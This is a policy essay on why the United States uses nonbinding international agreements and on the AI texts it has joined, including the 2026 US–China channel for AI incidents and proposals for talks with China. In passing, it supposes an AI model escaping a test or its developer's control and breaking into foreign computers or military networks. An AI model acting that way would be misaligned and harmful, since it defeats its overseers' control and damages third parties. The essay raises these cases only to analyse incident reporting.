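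Some members of Congress want to use the two-thirds rule to stop agreements they dislike. The AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, that would require the Senate's consent before the United States joined or rejoined any international climate agreement. The bill had 23 cosponsors, all Republicans. Others defend the rule on principle. Molly Nixon (2026) argues in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* that having to convince two-thirds of senators keeps the country's foreign commitments few and meaningful. On that view, a president who cannot get 67 votes should give up the agreement rather than change its form.

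### The limits of the president's own powers

A president who can't get a treaty through the Senate can ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary law, but a hostile or deadlocked Congress won't pass one. Unless an existing law or treaty already allows it, the president can then make a binding agreement only as a sole executive agreement, and those can cover few subjects.

The Supreme Court twice upheld one such agreement, in 1937 and 1942. Franklin Roosevelt had recognized the Soviet Union and settled financial claims with it on his own authority. The International Court of Justice later ordered the United States to review the convictions of José Medellín and other Mexicans whom state police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and his lawyers cited the claims cases. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008),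 the Supreme Court held that the power to settle claims was too narrow to cover the instruction.

*Medellín* concerned what a president can order state courts to do, not which agreements a president can make with other governments, so it is only indirect evidence of a limit on those agreements. Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer under Obama, takes a broader view of the president's power than most scholars do, and in practice the department has not confined sole executive agreements to recognizing governments and settling claims. Still, the further a sole executive agreement goes beyond those two subjects, the easier it is to attack as unconstitutional.

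Nonbinding agreements carry much less of this risk, because few people have challenged the president's power to make them. Bradley and colleagues think this combination of a hostile Congress and narrow presidential powers was the main reason the Obama administration chose nonbinding terms for both the Iran deal and the emissions targets in the Paris Agreement. In each case, American negotiators had no form of binding agreement that covered the subject and could withstand opposition in Congress. This explanation is well supported for agreements of this size.

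Presidents turned to nonbinding agreements more than a century ago, during a period when the Senate was complaining about ambitious executive agreements. In 1905 Theodore Roosevelt made an agreement to run the Dominican Republic's customs houses, and defended it by saying that it lasted only as long as the executive branch chose to carry it out. William Howard Taft, his secretary of war, called an agreement on the boundaries of authority around the Panama Canal "revocable at will", though later administrations continued to observe it. Robert Lansing told the Senate in 1919 that his agreement with Japan about China was not binding and merely declared the government's policy for as long as the president wanted to continue it.

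### What officials at the agencies say

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes an agreement with a foreign counterpart, the realistic alternative to a nonbinding text is an executive agreement under an existing law, not a treaty, so the difficulty of winning a two-thirds vote in the Senate doesn't affect the choice. The best evidence on how agencies choose between the two comes from interviews that Bradley and colleagues held, mostly in 2021. But the sample is small, and officials are unlikely to tell a researcher that they wanted to keep Congress uninformed.

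One attraction of nonbinding agreements is that they require less paperwork. To make a binding agreement, an agency must follow the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The agency needs the department's approval to start negotiating and again to conclude the agreement, and must then send the department a copy. The procedure does not apply to nonbinding agreements. Some agencies consult the department anyway, which an official at the Federal Trade Commission described as an exchange of emails in which the department approves the text or asks the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

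The Defense Department combines binding and nonbinding agreements to save time. It may first make one binding agreement with a foreign military to settle matters such as liability, property rights and logistical support. Officials then add nonbinding memoranda or annexes for particular programs without going through the full legal process each time.

Nonbinding agreements are also easier to leave, because international law does not restrict withdrawal from them. Negotiators still often write exit clauses into them, evidently because agencies want an orderly way out even when they have no legal duty to stay. Of the formal nonbinding agreements in the researchers' database, 65 percent have a clause on termination or withdrawal, as do 84 percent of those with an express statement that they are nonbinding.

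Being able to leave an agreement easily matters most to agencies that are unsure of their budgets. An EPA official explained that the agency often has neither dedicated funding nor a mandate from Congress for its work abroad, so it prefers agreements it can drop if the money runs out. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a binding agreement can also make each side's promises depend on the availability of funds, as many American agreements do. A nonbinding agreement mostly saves the EPA from having to negotiate that protection.

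An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division called nonbinding agreements "trust-building exercises". The division uses them with China, India, Russia and other countries that are newer to enforcing competition law, and may move to a binding agreement once the two sides know each other better. The United States has binding competition agreements with longstanding partners such as Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan. But the division's choices also seem to have depended on U.S. interests. It sought binding agreements early on, when it wanted foreign help enforcing a model of competition law that the United States was trying to export. Once other countries had adopted the model, it grew more cautious about binding itself to help them.

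Sometimes the other country determines whether an agreement is binding. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said her office generally preferred binding agreements for sharing information, because they put more emphasis on the commitment. But regulators in Canada, Australia, India and other common law countries can sign only nonbinding agreements with a foreign agency. A binding one has to go to a higher level of government, which can take years. This probably explains why the commission's 2013 agreement with Australia was nonbinding, while a nearly identical one with Vietnam was binding. In Colombia, the official said, a binding agreement "effectively takes an act of Congress". An official dealing with fisheries also said the choice depends largely on what the partner wants.

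Agencies do insist on binding agreements when they have something concrete to lose. The Federal Aviation Administration requires one whenever money or staff change hands. If it runs a safety workshop in Rwanda, for example, it wants an enforceable promise of payment from Rwanda and a binding waiver that protects its trainers from lawsuits. It has less need for a binding agreement to cover routine exchanges of information, because either side can stop sharing if the other does.

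Presidents' reasons for keeping joint statements nonbinding are easier to explain. A meeting leaves no time for ratification, and most of the promises in these statements are too general to enforce.

### Which reasons are peculiar to the United States

Oona Hathaway, one of the three researchers, told European legal advisers that the harder it is to make a binding agreement, the stronger the incentive to make a nonbinding one. But nonbinding agreements have also grown in countries where legislatures have little say over treaties, which suggests that the Senate is not the main reason for their growth. In Canada, as in most Commonwealth countries, the government can ratify a treaty without the legislature's approval. Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, wrote that some officials may regard the nonbinding memorandum as the norm and use a treaty only when they can't avoid it.

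Nonbinding agreements became more common in Canada and Germany even though both countries review them centrally. Growth abroad therefore cannot depend on avoiding review by foreign ministry lawyers, as it may in the United States. British guidance also tells departments to send draft memoranda to the Foreign Office for clearance, and to consult each other as much as they would for a treaty. Officials may not always follow these rules.

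The foreign officials and scholars whom Bradley and colleagues surveyed gave reasons for using nonbinding agreements that would apply almost anywhere. Regulators cooperate across borders more than they used to, and nonbinding agreements are quick to make, easy to change and easier to keep confidential. The increase in cooperation best explains why these agreements have become more common. They have always been quick and flexible, but regulators in the 1980s had fewer foreign counterparts to make them with.

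The causes specific to the United States are the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties, the narrow scope of sole executive agreements and the Circular 175 procedure. The first two matter most for the few ambitious agreements that divide Democrats and Republicans. If the Senate could approve treaties by a simple majority, presidents might well submit more of those agreements as treaties, but the Federal Trade Commission would still sign memoranda with foreign competition authorities. No study has measured how much each cause contributes. The interviews and foreign surveys identify motives but do not rank them, and the researchers' database does not record why an agency chose a binding or nonbinding agreement.

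### When a rival insists on a treaty

In 2001 George W. Bush wanted to cut the American nuclear arsenal without a treaty. According to Bradley and colleagues, he proposed a nonbinding agreement to Vladimir Putin. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* describes his preference as unilateral cuts, which would let the United States change the size of its arsenal again if new threats appeared. That flexibility worried Putin, who wanted a treaty to preserve some parity with the United States and make American plans more predictable.

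Russia asked for a "legally binding document" with limits, definitions and rules for counting and eliminating weapons, like those in the earlier START treaties. It also wanted a statement that American missile defences would not undermine its nuclear forces (Woolf 2005, *Nuclear Arms Control*). Senior American lawmakers also pressed for a treaty, and Bush gave way. In May 2002 he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, under which each country would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

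Putin got the binding treaty he wanted, but with little of the detail Russia had asked for. It had five articles and fewer than 500 words. Senators complained, according to Arms Control Today, that it did not require either country to destroy any warheads, follow a timetable or allow checks on the reductions. The limit was due to take effect on 31 December 2012, the same day the treaty was due to expire, so either country could have started rebuilding its arsenal on 1 January. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, before the limit took effect.

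The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty unanimously. Bush had already decided to make the cuts, and the treaty's terms left him almost as free as a nonbinding agreement would have, so he gave up little by agreeing to a binding one.

The case shows that a rival can get a binding agreement from a president who would rather avoid one, though the rival's demand may not have been enough on its own, because the senators wanted a treaty too. A binding agreement can also have weak terms. If China demanded one on advanced AI, a president could offer something as weak as the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections and a limit that expired on the day it took effect. Chinese negotiators who wanted more would have to bargain for each restriction separately, and each one they won could lose the president votes in the Senate.

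## What the United States has agreed with other countries on AI

The United States has joined more than a dozen international texts on AI since 2019. Only one of them, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, is a binding agreement, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The rest are nonbinding, and most are declarations that governments issued at summits. These are the main ones:

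| Date | Text | Others who joined | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | 41 countries at first | No, but it accepted a G20 version |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | more than 50 countries | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 9 countries and the EU | No |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention (binding) | 8 countries and the EU on the first day | No |
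| November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | China only | Yes |
| September–October 2025 | Technology Prosperity Deals | Britain, Japan and South Korea, separately | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | more than 80 countries | Yes |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | China only | Yes |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | China only | On the American account |

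### Declarations of principle, 2019 to 2024

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 with the support of the first Trump administration. Under the principles, governments should promote AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which does not bind members, though the OECD expects them to try to follow it and tracks their AI policies. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The most lasting result may be the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the European Union and the Council of Europe later adapted for their own binding rules.

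The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first of these texts to focus on the most advanced systems. The governments that signed it, including China's, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these systems. They promised to identify the risks together, develop their own policies for dealing with them and support a network of researchers. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

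In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. China co-sponsored it, and a few months later the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both resolutions are recommendations, and the American one does not cover military AI.

At Seoul in May 2024, the United States and a smaller group of leaders promised that their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would cooperate. Ministers from a larger group of countries, which did not include China, went further and said they would work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without measures to reduce them. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but that summit adopted no thresholds.

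The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024. Late that year they jointly tested one new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before the companies released them, then published the results. They could do this because both companies volunteered their models. The memorandum gave neither government any power over a company that refused.

The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures, including that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of military AI and that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The countries that endorsed it met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, but each country judges its own performance. An earlier draft also called for human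 control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before the final version.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", an idea that had come up a year earlier. Both governments included this in their own published accounts of the meeting, which confirms that both accepted it. The statement required no change in US policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. It is also narrow, since a human could still decide to launch based on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. Neither country offered the other any way to verify compliance.

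### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer there and helped negotiate the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

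A country that joins must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets out principles for this, among them transparency, accountability, equal treatment, privacy and reliability. It also imposes some more practical duties:

- People whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and must have somewhere to complain.
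- Each country must have a system for assessing and reducing the risks of AI to human rights and democracy, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.
- Each country must have an effective body to oversee compliance.
- Each country must report to the other members within two years of joining and regularly after that.

These duties are binding, but a country can meet them through new laws, existing laws or administrative measures, and it decides for itself which uses of AI, if any, to ban. The convention has no inspectors and no court of its own. Members discuss each other's reports at a conference and settle disputes by negotiation.

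The convention also treats companies differently from governments. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. American negotiators had pressed for this kind of flexibility, and the United States could probably use it to leave most of its AI industry under existing law.

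The exemptions matter more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore largely not apply to a company that trained the most capable model in the world and kept it in its own laboratory.

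Nothing suggests that the United States is moving towards ratification. Biden had less than five months left in office when his administration signed, and neither he nor Trump appears to have sent the convention to the Senate. A president might be able to join without the Senate, since the text allows a country to join by "ratification, acceptance or approval". In 2013 the Obama administration joined a convention on mercury pollution as an executive agreement, on the ground that American law already covered what it required. The same argument would be harder to make for AI, because Congress has passed few laws on the subject.

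Signing a treaty has a small legal effect even before ratification. Under a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification should not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. Trump could end that duty with a letter, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

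### Refusals and technology deals, 2025 to early 2026

In February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. The new US administration objected to international rules that might hold back American companies, but the statement contained no such rules, only general hopes about access, sustainability and trust. The refusal was mainly a sign that the administration would be more selective about what it endorsed.

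The agreements the Trump administration did want were mostly about trade and technology. In September and October 2025 it signed nonbinding memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, covering AI and other subjects such as quantum computing and nuclear or space technology. The governments intend to promote AI exports, align their AI policies in ways that favour innovation, and have their AI institutes work together on measuring what advanced models can do. This continued the technical cooperation of the Biden years, although the administration had by then dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

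The text of the British deal made its start depend on progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal over trade complaints that had little to do with AI, and Britain had no legal remedy.

Also in December 2025, the United States and a small group of allies signed the Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply of minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration deals with access to the materials needed to build advanced AI and contains little about how AI should be built.

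In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the successor to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The New Delhi text is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, training for workers, and AI for science. It also mentions secure and trustworthy AI, but its initiatives are voluntary. More governments endorsed it than had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, though it committed them to less on safety.

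### The US–China talks of 2026

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024 and led to no joint text. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and focused on security and managing risk, while China seemed to regard the talks more as a way to steady the overall relationship, as it had with talks on climate.

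When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite plan, in which the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The list of results that China published after the next summit does not include such a protocol.

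The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported in July that they would. China's Commerce Ministry said the session took place during the two sides' eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At least for that session, the subject had moved from security officials to economic ones. This gave it a regular place on the calendar, since the trade negotiators meet often, but it also put AI safety in the same talks as tariffs.

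#### The September agreement on a channel for AI incidents

After Xi's state visit, the two governments published separate accounts. China's is more useful on AI because it is so short. AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under that point, the countries promise to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

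The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet and the Chinese list agree about the AI safety channel, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. They differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no change of name, and Chinese reports were still using "AI" in November.

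The difference is probably only in wording, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But if the channel were only for superintelligent systems in the usual sense, meaning systems far more capable than any human, the governments might never use it. A careful agreement would define the term, yet neither government has published a definition.

The channel is almost certainly nonbinding, even though China's list uses the verb "agree", which the State Department tells its negotiators to keep out of nonbinding texts. The list uses the same verb for building "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is too vague for a court to identify a breach. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be a separate document, and it could be more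 detailed than anything the two countries have yet agreed on AI.

The United States and China have not publicly explained how their AI channel is supposed to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes from a test and breaks into computers in Singapore. The published texts do not say whether China should tell the United States, how soon, or what it should disclose about the model. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

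Even a well-designed channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link for such incidents.

#### Whether the November dialogue took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no promise to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

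Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the working session that China had promised in its September list. The session had not yet taken place on 17 November, and the Chinese account of the summit does not mention it. Neither government seems to have announced a date, participants or results. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Public evidence does not confirm that experts exchanged any testing methods.

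#### The November understanding on military AI

Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe three different results on AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article's headline calls this an agreement, although Trump described a shared opinion. He also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

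Back in Washington the next day, Bessent described a commitment about weapons and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

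A promise that a human will take part in every military decision is very different from a promise that a human will take part in launching major operations. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. Navies might have to change how they use those guns under the first promise, but not under the second. The second would also let a commander order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose the targets. It would change little for the United States. Pentagon policy already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without banning autonomous weapons.

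The official Chinese account contains neither promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent said, and broader in that it isn't limited to the military, but it is only something Xi said the countries should do. The account does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xinhua could have reported any agreement on military AI alongside it.

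The White House has previously reported more agreement at these summits than China did. After the May meeting, it claimed that the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China's September list did include a milder version of the first claim, that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. China may yet confirm the understanding on military AI in the same way, and it will have another chance when the leaders meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

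Until then, the 2024 Lima statement is better evidence of what China has accepted, although it covers only nuclear weapons. Bessent cited no written text for the new understanding, and more than a week after the summit neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If no text exists, Congress may receive nothing, because the Case Act's rules on nonbinding agreements assume there is a document to send.

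### What the promises cover

Governments have found it easiest to agree on sharing information. The agreements made at Bletchley and Seoul, the memoranda with allies and the talks with China all provide for it in some form. It has produced most of the visible results, including the joint tests of 2024 and the International AI Safety Report. The United States has reached agreement with both allies and China on one other subject, human control of weapons. It has agreed on trade, investment and supply chains only with allies.

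Few of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a government has kept them. The convention's deadline for reports is specific enough, but it doesn't apply to the United States. China's September list gave a month for the next AI exchange, but the public can't tell whether the exchange happened. None of the texts gives a figure for computing power, a list of forbidden capabilities or a deadline for companies.

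None of these agreements limits what a company or a government may build. The nuclear statement and the military declaration concern how armed forces use AI. The convention requires its members to consider banning some uses but lets them decide against it. The Seoul ministers came closest when they promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, but they did not say that anyone would have to stop on reaching one.

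The United States uses its own laws, rather than an agreement with China, to try to limit what China can build. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Companies that break these restrictions face penalties.

The AI agreements could have been stricter without being binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was nonbinding, but it set exact limits on how much uranium Iran could enrich and let inspectors check compliance. The United States has not yet asked another country to accept similar limits on AI, or offered to accept them itself.

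## The case for nonbinding AI agreements

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that asking China for limits of that kind now would be a mistake. They want American and Chinese experts to meet regularly and compare what they know, and they write that the two governments "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". Other supporters of nonbinding agreements would accept firmer promises but give similar reasons for keeping them nonbinding. They argue that AI changes too quickly for treaties. They also argue that a nonbinding agreement can start at once, and that agencies that understand the technology can run it while governments learn what they would be willing to commit to.

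### Speed and learning

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Palacio (2026) argues that AI is advancing much faster than society's capacity to absorb it, and concludes that the world needs shared oversight and verification. Supporters of nonbinding agreements see the same gap and conclude that treaties will arrive too late.

Events in 2026 showed how quickly the problems an AI treaty would address can change. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it publicly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but not on the more capable Mythos 5.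 Diplomats who began drafting a treaty on access to such models in April would have faced a different problem by July. Even the short, uncontroversial Moscow Treaty waited more than nine months for the Senate's vote.

A nonbinding agreement can take effect on the day officials sign it. The American and British AI institutes were jointly testing new models within months of signing their memorandum. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) points out that fairly junior officials who know the subject can conclude such agreements themselves. Nonbinding agreements also cover major matters. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) finds them in fields from exchange rates to nuclear weapons, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union used informal agreements to end the Cuban missile crisis.

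Nonbinding rules are also easier to change. Suppose ten governments agree to use a fixed set of questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A year later every new model answers all of them, so the test no longer picks out the dangerous ones. Under a treaty, a government that switched to a harder test without the others' consent could be in breach. Under a nonbinding agreement, it could switch, explain why, and hope the others followed. Guzman and Meyer argue that governments sometimes choose nonbinding rules for this reason. But a government could just as easily drop the test because its own companies were doing badly on it.

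Legal scholars applied this argument to AI some years ago. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) describes a collection of articles on soft law as an alternative to regulation, which can "quickly become outdated". Bradley and colleagues add that when an issue is "in a state of flux", a nonbinding agreement lets governments gain experience and learn where their interests lie. AI testing fits this description well because governments are still working out which tests to trust.

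### When legal force adds little

Lipson explains that governments use treaties to make their promises more credible by staking the country's reputation on them. A treaty is worth the trouble if the other side might be tempted to break its promise, but it adds little if neither side would gain by doing so.

Guzman and Meyer give the Olympic Games as an example. Several cities may want to host, but once the International Olympic Committee has chosen one, the others have no reason to stage rival games, so no treaty needs to forbid them. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because everyone mainly needs to settle on the same answer. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argues in *Soft Law, Authoritative Advice, and Nonbinding Agreements* that for recurrent coordination problems "it makes no practical difference whether the agreement is non-binding or not".

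Invented scores can illustrate how a coordination problem differs from one in which a government gains by cheating. A higher score means a better outcome for that government.

| Agreement | Both keep it | Only one keeps it | Neither keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same test for AI models | 3 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Stop training more powerful models | 3 each | 4 for the cheat, 1 for the other | 2 each |

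A government that abandons the common test falls from 3 to 0, so it has no reason to do so. A government that secretly keeps training rises from 3 to 4. If breaking a treaty took away 2 points through lost reputation or retaliation, cheating would leave it with 2, less than the 3 it gets by complying. Legal force could therefore matter a great deal for the second agreement, provided that other governments detected the breach and penalized it.

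The coordination argument applies best to shared test methods. If American and British officials test the same model in different ways, neither can rely on the other's results. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that common standards can provide "a comparable baseline for evaluations". Governments may argue about whose test to adopt, but once they have chosen one, none gains much by quietly using another.

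Nonbinding agreements also suit crisis contacts, because both sides want to know whom to call, on what line and in which language. Either side may still refuse to talk, as China did after the balloon incident of 2023, but a legal duty to answer would be hard to enforce in a crisis.

Incident warnings suit nonbinding agreements less well. If criminals steal a powerful model, both governments benefit from an early warning. But if a Chinese company's own model escapes its control, China may prefer to keep quiet, because a warning could embarrass the company and reveal what the model can do. The United States would be tempted to do the same. The new US–China channel for AI incidents will be most useful if it carries this second kind of warning, but these are the warnings a nonbinding promise is least likely to secure.

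The case for nonbinding agreements does not extend to limits on training, computing power or dangerous capabilities, because each side could gain by cheating. Nonbinding limits are still possible. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each followed SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States never ratified, for several years on condition that the other did too. But each could watch the other's missiles by satellite, and by 1984 Ronald Reagan was accusing the Soviets of violations.

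Guzman and Meyer add that the coordination argument holds only if governments are fairly sure their interests will not change. If they are unsure, a treaty may be safer. AI makes it hard to be sure. Two governments might share testing methods until one of them used those methods to find that a new model could break into the other's military networks. Faster change in AI increases governments' need for flexible agreements, but it also gives them less reason to assume that nobody will want to cheat.

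### The Basel accords

The Basel accords on banking are the most developed example of nonbinding standards that become domestic law. In 1974 the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid, and the central bank governors of a group of rich countries set up a committee in Basel, Switzerland. According to GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), the committee now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions.

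The committee's best-known standards concern capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. A bank multiplies each loan or other asset by a weight for its riskiness, adds up the results, and must hold capital worth at least a set percentage of the total. For example, a $100 million loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as $50 million. If the minimum is 8 percent, the bank needs $4 million of capital against that loan.

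Working groups of officials draft each standard, estimate its effect on banks and publish it for comment, and then the committee adopts it by consensus. The standard itself has no legal force, but the committee expects each member to write it into its own country's rules. American regulators do this under powers Congress has already given them, and the resulting rules are legally binding on American banks.

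The first accord, in 1988, gave the main banking countries a common minimum for capital, and more than 100 countries have since adopted at least some of the standards, even though they are not binding. The standards were too weak to prevent the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks that had met them still failed. One weakness was that they gave banks too much freedom to estimate their own risks, and the committee later reduced that freedom.

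Basel is encouraging for AI in one respect, because its standards have spread even though capital rules are not a pure coordination problem. A country could help its banks compete by letting them hold less capital, and American negotiators wanted foreign banks to face requirements closer to those at home. The standards spread partly because regulators want their own banks to survive. A government that feared its own companies' AI models might have a similar reason to test them whatever other countries did.

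Basel is poor evidence for speed, though. Nobody had to ratify the committee's latest major reforms, the final part of Basel III, but negotiating them still took from 2011 to 2019. American regulators did not propose rules to carry out many of these reforms until September 2023, and had not finished them by March 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *Basel committee reaffirms commitment to Basel III framework* (2024) explains that the process stalled after the regulators proposed requirements much stricter than the committee's. In late 2024 the committee unanimously repeated that members should adopt the reforms in full, but it could not make the United States do so.

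The larger difficulty for AI is the lack of a regulator. The American members of the Basel committee can write binding rules for banks and supervise them. No American agency has comparable powers over AI companies, so the joint tests of 2024 depended on companies volunteering. An AI committee modelled on Basel could agree on a standard that its American members might have no way to impose.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting AI supervision with a contract instead of a law. It cites the New York clearing house, an association of banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled the banks that failed. Legislation later took over the job. The paper says of its own proposal that "a law is how it lasts", so on its account voluntary supervision can fill the gap for a while,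 but a Basel for AI would eventually need Congress.

### Proposals for talks with China

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this difficulty by asking for less. Under their plan, experts from American and Chinese agencies would meet often to compare how they test models before release and how they keep them under control. They would start with a short list of risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological, chemical and nuclear weapons
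- errors by AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure

Under what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "parallel" approach, the United States and China would each adopt a safety measure because it thinks the measure is sensible, whether or not the other does the same. Neither would trade concessions. The model is the Lima statement of 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say that each government had its own reasons for the policy, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

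The talks would also exclude several disputes, including those over American export controls on chips and Chinese access to the best American models. They could cover how to make open-source models safer, but the United States should not use them to press China to stop releasing such models, since China would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. Each country should send both senior officials and technical experts. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent mainly experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

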